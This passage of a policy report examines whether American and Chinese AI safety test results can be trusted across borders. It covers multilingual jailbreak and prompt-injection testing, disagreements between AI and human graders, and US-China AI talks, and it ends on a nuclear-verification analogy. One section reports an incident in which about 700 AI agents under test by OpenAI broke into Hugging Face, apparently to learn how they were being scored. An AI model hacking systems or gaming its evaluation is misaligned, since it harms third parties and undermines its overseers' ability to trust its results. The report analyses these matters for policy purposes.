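The reading test included questions that the passage could not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for this test, and their highest and lowest scores were 9.4 points apart, though each score was correct for its own prompt. That spread is wider than most of the gaps CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6. CAISI tested both of those models itself, which removes much of the concern about differences in prompts. Those differences could still distort a comparison between a Chinese laboratory's score for one model and CAISI's score for another.

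The American institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (February 2025). The exercise had a multilingual part and a cybersecurity part led by the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full multilingual results. Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 with up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, violent and non-violent crime,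 intellectual property and jailbreaks.

People who spoke each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable. On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model got which score. The safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English than in other languages, with a gap between English and the best language of 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. A laboratory testing in Mandarin and one testing in English could therefore accurately report different levels of safety for the same model.

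An AI judge also graded the answers, and its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common reason was that the model began with a warning but then gave the harmful help anyway, and the judge based its grade only on the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man at a known address. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer, but the human grader did not.

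This is another reason to be cautious about the finding that an American and a Chinese judge nearly always agreed on politically sensitive answers. Two judges can agree because the same opening warning misled both.

Human graders had difficulties too. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. American and Chinese graders would have the same problem wherever their countries' laws differ, and more often on political subjects.

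No mainland Chinese institution helped with the Mandarin tests. Singapore ran them, and Australia repeated them independently on a slightly different computing set-up.

### Agents, tools and chance

The third exercise, which members published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, both of which used anonymous models. In the part Singapore led, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. To pass, the agents had to refuse openly fraudulent tasks, ignore malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages, and safely finish innocent tasks that were easy to handle carelessly.

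The larger agent passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures combine safety with competence, because an agent that could not use its tools failed the innocent tasks. Incompetence could also raise a score. In the tests on leaks of sensitive information, the smaller agent scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

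Two AI judges graded the agents, and they disagreed with human graders more often than the judge in the second exercise had. Depending on the language, the disagreement rate was 15–36% for one judge and 23–41% for the other. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. If a Beijing laboratory used these judges in Mandarin and a London laboratory used them in English, the first might grade too strictly and the second too leniently.

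Britain led the cybersecurity part. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 hacking challenges. They gave each model ten attempts per task and changed one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that only these three members ran the tests.

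The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any test setting did. In one comparison, the stronger model solved about 68% of InterCode tasks and 11% of Cybench tasks. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, partly because the models found ways to work without the missing tool. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely raised scores. That result may not hold for stronger models, since Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in UK AISI's tests.

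Chance had a large effect on the results of individual tasks. On about half of the InterCode tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Shanghai AI Laboratory gave each model only one attempt per hacking challenge. A foreign laboratory that repeated its tests honestly would therefore probably get different results on many individual challenges, although the averages should be closer.

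The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so the scores probably understate what the models could do.

The report contradicts itself on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the main analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E but not Model F, while the list of key findings reverses the two models. An American reader who takes Shanghai AI Laboratory's inconsistent hacking scores as a sign of bad faith would have to suspect these friendly institutes of it too.

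### Guidance instead of a fourth exercise

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no further joint exercise as of October 2026. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, but only as a pair. The members have instead been writing down how to test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that by February 2026 they had agreed that testers should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They had not settled what testers should withhold because it might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

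The first shared guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed in July. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers the settings and scoring rules that two testers must match before they can compare results. Singapore and the United States had differed on these in 2024. The guidance is public, so a Chinese laboratory could follow it without joining the Network.

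### When a gap suggests bad faith

Three institutes with no reason to deceive one another got different scores when they tested the same model on primary-school arithmetic. A difference between American and Chinese results is therefore weak evidence that either side is cheating, unless both sides agreed on a testing procedure beforehand.

In a hypothetical example, an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that a Chinese laboratory is distorting its results. Without a common procedure, honest testers' results might differ by more than five points in 60% of comparisons, and dishonest testers' results in 90%. A gap of that size would raise the official's suspicion only to 27%. If a common procedure cut the honest figure to 5%, the same gap would raise it to 82%. Agreeing on a procedure would thus help the official tell honest testers from dishonest ones.

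A dishonest tester can also use the same facts as an excuse. A laboratory that wants a rival's model to look weak can cut the model's reasoning short and blame the budget. Honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the tester's own side, so a long run of mistakes that all favour one country's models would be suspicious even if each had an innocent explanation.

The three institutes could also inspect each other's code and logs. CAISI and the Chinese laboratories have no such arrangement, so nobody has traced the differences between their scores in this way.

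### Who controlled the joint tests

Institutes in the network differ in their power to check a result. Adan and colleagues separate design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control of the computers, data, money and access to models. They used the published reports to record what each member had done. The table counts only exercises in which an institute had a recorded role, and the last column covers those in which the institute led or designed something new.

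| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan, United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

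Singapore and Britain led every exercise, ran the main tests and supplied most of the scoring tools. The United States co-led only the first. It advised on the cybersecurity part of the second and took no part in the third, though the third used CAISI's version of Cybench. A Chinese official who dismissed the later results as American would be exaggerating, although Britain and Singapore both have close ties to the United States.

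Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore's institute ran them and provided the scoring framework. Kenya therefore had little control over tools that worked badly in Kiswahili, one of its own languages. The AI judges disagreed with people most often in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi. Adan and colleagues are cautious about explaining this division of work, because the reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did. Canada, a rich country, also ran no models, and either country may have preferred its role.

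If China joined in the role Kenya had, its researchers would use rules written by others to grade Mandarin answers that Singapore had generated. They could dispute a grade, but they couldn't tell whether Singapore had run the model properly. Australia's role would be much more useful to them because Australia reran the Mandarin tests itself.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead part of an exercise, get direct access to the models and be free to publish separately. Even rivals could easily arrange such access to open-weight models, but access to a closed model would raise the same American fears as the Chinese request for Claude Mythos.

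### An agency and a network

CAISI has its own staff and runs its own tests, while CnAISDA is a coalition whose Chinese name means "research network". According to Singer and colleagues, its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, and both CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which are under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua.

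CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government at home. When Singer and colleagues described it in 2025, it had no testing arm, though several of its members tested models on their own. Its leaders said they had the government's support. Singer and colleagues found this claim credible but could not establish CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government.

This makes it hard to know whom CAISI should approach about a shared test. CnAISDA could discuss one, but a member such as Shanghai AI Laboratory would have to run it, and CnAISDA may not be able to make a member follow a procedure or release its logs. Singer and colleagues think the loose structure was attractive partly because Beijing did not have to choose a single champion among its institutions. A joint test would require it to choose one, at least temporarily. American officials might also worry about CCID, which has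 an arm that does testing for the defence industry and could learn from any methods the Americans shared.

These difficulties are significant but not decisive. France's institute is also a coalition, and it ran its own tests in the third exercise. CAISI cannot make commitments for the NSA, which now has the main say over the American tests that matter most to Beijing.

China has meanwhile promoted its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping put it forward at the Asia-Pacific summit in autumn 2025, according to China Focus, and China launched it in 2026. The United States is unlikely to join, because a senior White House official told the UN Security Council a month before the summit that the country rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A forum for governments also does not automatically have people to test AI systems. If the organisation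 published test results, Washington would have much the same reasons to doubt them as Beijing has to doubt results from a network that includes CAISI.

### Bodies that meet both sides

Singapore has the best connections for a shared test. Its institute ran models in all three exercises, including the Mandarin tests. Its government also hosted the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. China Focus reports that the list had 88 signatories from 11 countries, including researchers from China.

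Senior scientists from both countries have met five times since October 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that included AI systems copying themselves. Yao and Yoshua Bengio both attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which began as a British project involving 30 countries, according to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report*. Its advisory panel of government nominees has included a Chinese scientist. Its writers review other people's tests and run none for the report.

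Two channels deal mainly with policy and vocabulary. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks since 2019 and published a glossary with American and Chinese definitions side by side. Concordia AI has written papers with the Carnegie Endowment.

China Focus argues that this kind of cooperation grew while official cooperation collapsed. The growth has been in statements, papers and definitions, and none of these bodies appears to have brought American and Chinese testers together to test a model. The closest thing to common ground is shared software. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs its tests on Inspect, the British program that the American, British and Singaporean institutes also used in 2024.

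Neither of the first two exercises included a Chinese model. Singapore's institute could test Kimi K3 without permission from Washington or Beijing, because anyone can download the model. It could then send its test code and logs to CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each could check them for mistakes, as the three institutes did in 2024, and the two organizations would not have to meet.

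## Government talks on AI from Geneva to the 2026 dialogue

American and Chinese testers do not seem to have worked on a model together, but their governments have held official talks on AI since May 2024. Officials at these talks could share a test result, answer questions about it and learn which parts the other side accepts, but neither government has announced doing so. So far they have agreed on a few principles, a regular dialogue and a channel for warnings, none of which requires them to accept each other's test results.

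### Geneva, May 2024

At their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi arranged the first talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each side published its own summary. The White House wrote that the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and that the United States had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". China's foreign ministry wrote that China had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

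Neither summary mentioned a test, and in May 2024 the governments had few test results to discuss. CAISI's predecessor published the tests it ran with Britain late that year, and Shanghai AI Laboratory's comparison of 18 models came out in July 2025. The Americans were therefore complaining about China's conduct, and the Chinese about the American response, before either side had shown the other any test results.

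In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, an agreement that *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits to the Geneva meeting. Each government already had its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so neither had to trust the other's evidence. The two sides then held no formal talks on AI risks for about two years.

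Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, has proposed extending this agreement to other nuclear powers and adding detailed procedures for assessing risk. The procedures would be much harder to agree on without test results, because the two governments would need some shared idea of how often an AI missile warning system makes mistakes to decide which uses of AI in it are too dangerous.

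### From Beijing to New York

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the talks. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but he gave no agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted talks on "AI protocols" that would stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. Before the visit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a broader "race to the top" on safety in which both countries would "check brakes before setting off".

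Bessent's aim would affect the two countries unequally, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed. A Chinese official could agree that criminals might misuse Kimi K3 and still suspect that Washington mainly wanted to end free Chinese releases.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first on AI under the Trump administration. Asia Times (2026) reported that model risks and intellectual property would top the agenda. It added that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. These commentators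 were already discounting whatever the Americans might present.

The two sides met in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of their trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the discussion. The commerce ministry's account, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), lists tariffs, a trade council and an investment council among the trade subjects. On AI, it reports only that the two sides held their first dialogue under the trade mechanism, without describing what they discussed.

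Diplomats and technology officials handled the Geneva talks. A Fudan University research centre said one practical reason for the move to trade negotiators was that they meet often, which makes them a dependable channel. The centre also expected the change to shift the dialogue towards trade-related subjects such as export controls.

That would make it harder for either side to accept a test result. A Chinese negotiator who concedes that a Chinese model has weak safeguards gives the Americans an argument to use when the talks turn to chips. An engineer from Shanghai AI Laboratory would risk much less by making the same concession to an engineer from CAISI, and would be better able to judge whether it was justified.

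### Two names for one dialogue

Xi visited Washington a few days later, and both governments published lists of what the presidents had agreed on. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text on AI, and Shenzhen News' *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (2026) reprints the Chinese one.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
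| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Warnings | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. Neither the Chinese list nor the English announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "super intelligence".

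The difference in names probably has little practical effect, though a reader who takes "super intelligence" in its usual sense could think the dialogue excludes today's models. The two governments would have to settle questions of scope like this before they could agree on which models to test.

The two texts otherwise match closely, and neither mentions testing in its passage on the dialogue. The governments agreed to exchange "views", which does not require evidence.

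### Beijing's terms

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had published some of China's conditions for the talks on 30 August, three weeks before the New York meeting. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the account's writers ruled out "substantive" discussions until the United States proved that its own AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. They also wanted all the participants to jointly distinguish "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition".

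In the Center for American Progress's translation, the writers also asked for third-party audits of American companies. They reportedly proposed joint testing for capabilities that could cause serious harm.

These terms cover most of what Beijing would need to act on an American result. Joint tests would let Chinese engineers check the measurement. A jointly set threshold would give China a say in what counts as a danger. Proof that the rules bind American companies would make the remedy look less like a ploy to hold back Chinese companies, since a government with only that aim would be reluctant to restrict its own.

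The terms could also have been a polite refusal. Washington could hardly prove what rules its companies follow while it was withholding the text of its own testing framework. If the standard is third-party audits, Chinese companies do not meet it either, because nobody routinely checks what they disclose under their safety commitments.

The tone of the post also made it harder for Americans to accept the terms. The post, titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", accused Claude of covert monitoring. The charge had some basis, because Anthropic had admitted to hiding tracking code in its programming tool. But the post also described American proposals for control as an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies", and an American reader could fairly conclude that no evidence from an American company would satisfy its writers.

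Bloomberg describes Yuyuan Tantian as an account that officials frequently use to signal policy thinking. But it isn't a ministry, and the government can make a demand there and later drop it without publicly backing down. The New York talks went ahead although Washington had not visibly met the post's conditions. Either the conditions were an opening bid, or Beijing did not consider the talks substantive. The post is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wanted Washington to hear, but weaker evidence of what it would insist on.

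Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, had stated a similar condition in May. She wrote that China would not accept being drawn passively into "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US", or into American risk assessments and technology reviews. She is an academic and was not announcing policy. But her version is easier to negotiate over because she also listed what China could exchange: model evaluation methods, red-teaming methods and safety incident reports.

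Cai objects to American control over the framework, which does not rule out accepting American measurements. A Chinese laboratory could confirm CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on a hacking test and still reject CAISI's view of what the score means for national security. Cai also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors could easily lead to restrictions on open-source models.

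By October, Yuyuan Tantian's writers were more optimistic. In a post of 2 October, which appears in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, they cited people involved in China's side of the negotiations, who told them that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The writers expected progress on three subjects:

- How to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control.
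- Which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not.
- How to give China a full part in discussions of AI governance and let more countries be heard.

The writers did not repeat the demand that Washington first prove its rules. They also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could build trust with China sooner than the federal government could. California already requires developers of advanced models to publish some safety information, which Chinese readers can use without an agreement between the two governments.

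### What Washington offered

The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC in September that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks. He named AI agents that escape control and non-state actors who use AI for cyberattacks. His goal is close to the first subject on Yuyuan Tantian's October list, so both sides seem to have accepted that they needed definitions first.

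The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent went further in a speech in New York on 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a fuller copy of the story, quotes him as saying he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

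This was the clearest official statement so far that testing belonged in the talks, but Bessent was offering methods rather than results. Methods would still be useful, because a common procedure would make American and Chinese scores easier to compare. Cai had also named evaluation methods as something to exchange, so this may be the most promising overlap between the two sides.

Bessent may have trouble delivering it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, not the Treasury, so he would need the cooperation of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bring its engineers to a meeting. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he later played down their differences. The NSA has the most authority over the secret cyber tests.

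Trump was less enthusiastic than Bessent. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Because the two men differed, Chinese officials could not be sure that an American promise to test models before release would last.

### The November round

It is unclear whether officials held the November round, but Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules.

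The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump can reject global rules and favour rules between two countries without contradicting himself, but he did not describe what the rules with China would be.

Bessent described a narrower agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would allow many small automated actions that the first would forbid. Without a published text, neither government can hold the other to the stricter version.

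The Reuters story mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue and no exchange of test results. On 24 November, the magazine Caixin published an essay by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a photo caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent wanted to compare tests at that same stage.

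Part of the uncertainty comes from the September texts. The Korea Times read the White House's promise of another "exchange" by November as referring to the presidents' meeting. If that is right, Washington could count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange. China's wording, however, better fits a meeting of officials. Either way, the public record for November contains statements by politicians but no test results. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

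### A channel for warnings

Bessent described the incident channel as a way for either side to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a warning would go against the sender's interest, so the other side would have good reason to believe it.

Silence would be much harder to interpret than a warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given month, and a government reports 60% of real incidents and sends a false alarm in 1% of quiet months. A month of silence lowers the probability of an incident to about 4%. If the government reports only 20% of real incidents, silence lowers it only to about 8%, so the other side learns almost nothing. A warning would be fairly convincing in both cases, raising the probability to 87% in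 the first and 69% in the second.

This is a good argument for the reporting rules on Yuyuan Tantian's October list. A deadline and a clear definition would make it harder to keep quiet and would make a broken promise easier to recognise. Neither was public by mid-November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. According to the later EconoTimes article, there was no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

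Even with good rules, officials would face the disclosure dilemma whenever an incident involved an unpatched software flaw. In a short first warning, they could leave out technical details and state only what kind of system had failed, whether the agents were still active and what the other country should look for.

### Distillation and chips

A commercial dispute over distillation, or training a model on a rival model's outputs, affects how each side reads the other's evidence. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba of "illicitly" using Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that Alibaba has not responded. OpenAI and Google have also complained about the use of their models in China.

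If the distillation accusation is true, it weakens one Chinese argument, because a company that copied an American model's abilities cannot easily blame an American tester for finding them dangerous. But distillation does not make a model any safer or more dangerous than its test results show. A criminal could still use a copied ability, so copying is not a reason for Americans to dismiss a Chinese model's high score.

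The accusation also makes it harder for Chinese institutions to test American models. A laboratory testing Claude's abilities thoroughly would send it thousands of prompts and keep the answers, as would a company that wanted to train on them. Anthropic blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, though Bloomberg reports that many seem to have kept using them. If a Chinese tester without permission published accurate results, Americans might mainly ask how it got access. The two governments could address this by approving named testers and limiting what they may do with the answers.

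The other dispute is over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these curbs among the threats to the improvement in relations. Bessent defended the curbs and said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

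The Reuters account of that interview includes no test result to support the word "dangerous". Bessent could have cited the British and American tests of Kimi K3, which a Chinese engineer could have partly checked by running the model. Instead, Chinese readers had no evidence to check, and they had an obvious reason to suspect his motive because he made the remark while discussing chip controls.

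Chinese officials have reason to expect that any American finding of danger will become an argument for tighter controls. American officials have reason to expect that Beijing will call any safety measure containment, even one that would protect Chinese networks. The chip restrictions may also make testing more expensive in China, because running a large open-weight model through thousands of long tasks takes a lot of computing power.

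China also objects to exclusive groups of countries. Three days before the summit, a journalist asked Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokesperson, about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She answered, according to Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), that countries should not divide the field by ideology or form small, closed circles. Beijing might therefore find a result endorsed by all ten signatories less persuasive than one from a single laboratory that let Chinese engineers see its logs.

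### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The incident differs from a benchmark score as evidence because no tester chose the prompts to make a rival look bad, and Hugging Face, as the victim, could contradict a false account.

The incident also hurt OpenAI, which called it a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In August, the independent American evaluator METR had published its own examination, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

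Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET and a former member of OpenAI's board, has argued that such evidence could influence China if presented honestly. There are good reasons to think she is right. The evidence embarrasses an American company and an administration that boasts of American leadership in AI, so Beijing can't easily dismiss it as propaganda. China also shares the danger, since Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, distribute their models through Hugging Face, and Chinese companies are building their own agents.

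Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory already cite METR's findings and American companies' warnings about their own products, and they did not need an agreement between governments to do so.

The argument is weaker about what Beijing would do next. A Chinese official could accept every fact in METR's account and conclude that American companies are careless. Bessent made a similar point in September, when he blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in and said laboratories were free to slow down whenever they liked. A Chinese company with better managers has little to worry about if bad management was the whole cause, but Alibaba and Moonshot face the same problem if capable agents tend to behave this way when developers test them hard. METR's finding about the agents' motive somewhat supports the second explanation, because every developer scores its agents' work.

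METR is also American and presumably relied on OpenAI for much of what it examined, so a sceptic in Beijing could wonder what OpenAI held back. The main points of the published account are still probably true, because the account was damaging to OpenAI, and a company that wanted to protect itself would have left out the most damaging facts first.

The Chinese response is hard to establish. In August, Yuyuan Tantian claimed that American frontier models had developed in a "distorted direction", but the charges Bloomberg reports were about Claude's handling of user data. Its October post said that both countries would need to know at once if a model escaped or got out of control. That fits the July incident, which the passage does not name. China's national standards committee expanded its guidance on agents in September, but it had probably begun drafting the new pages before the break-in.

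These responses are consistent with Toner's argument, but they do not show that the break-in changed anyone's mind. The evidence would be stronger if the Chinese government asked Chinese developers to check their own agents for similar behaviour, or if a Chinese company disclosed that it had found some.

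## How the United States and the Soviet Union settled a dispute over nuclear test measurements

For most of the 1980s, American and Soviet officials argued about the size of Soviet nuclear explosions. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions on site. The measurements agreed fairly well, and two years later the US Senate approved the treaty behind the dispute. The United States and China do not appear to have let each other test an AI model in a similar way.

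### A limit of 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries had often tested larger weapons. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a Russian account, cites media reports of seven American tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, and official data showing 18 Soviet ones.

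The 150-kiloton limit had little to do with measurement. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the proposal to 150 because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

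Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, but the Senate did not approve the treaty, partly because measurements of test yields were not accurate enough. The treaty would have made later measurements much more accurate, because once it was in force, each side had to tell the other the true yields of two tests in each geologically distinct testing area. However, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, said that many experts doubted the value of such an exchange because neither side had a right to check the other's figures.

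### From ground motion to kilotons

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. Seismologists measure how far the first waves move the ground at distant stations, correct for distance and convert the result to a magnitude. Each extra unit of magnitude means ten times as much movement. They then use explosions of known yield to find the constants *a* and *b* in a formula:

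magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The US government kept its own constants secret. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) quotes published constants for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and for the American site in Nevada.

| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |
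| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so a 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81, or 2.67, as the logarithm of the yield. The analyst would estimate the yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the legal limit.

The rock under the two sites accounts for the difference. Nevada is in a geologically young region, and the hot, possibly partly molten rock deep below the test site absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and transmits the waves well. A bomb exploded there therefore moves the ground at distant stations about two and a half times as much as the same bomb exploded in Nevada.

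American scientists had seen this effect in one of their own tests. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot in Alaska, where the rock also transmits seismic waves well, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. American scientists could therefore see, without trusting Soviet figures, that the formula failed outside Nevada.

The right correction for Semipalatinsk was harder to establish without an explosion of known size there. In 1977 a panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that Soviet magnitudes needed correcting. It recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

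With the constants in the table, the full correction at 150 kilotons is 0.40 magnitude units. An analyst who cautiously subtracted only 0.20 would estimate a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 265 kilotons, and any Soviet test above about 81 kilotons would look like a violation. The government later raised its correction several times, which reduced the error.

### The charge that Moscow was cheating

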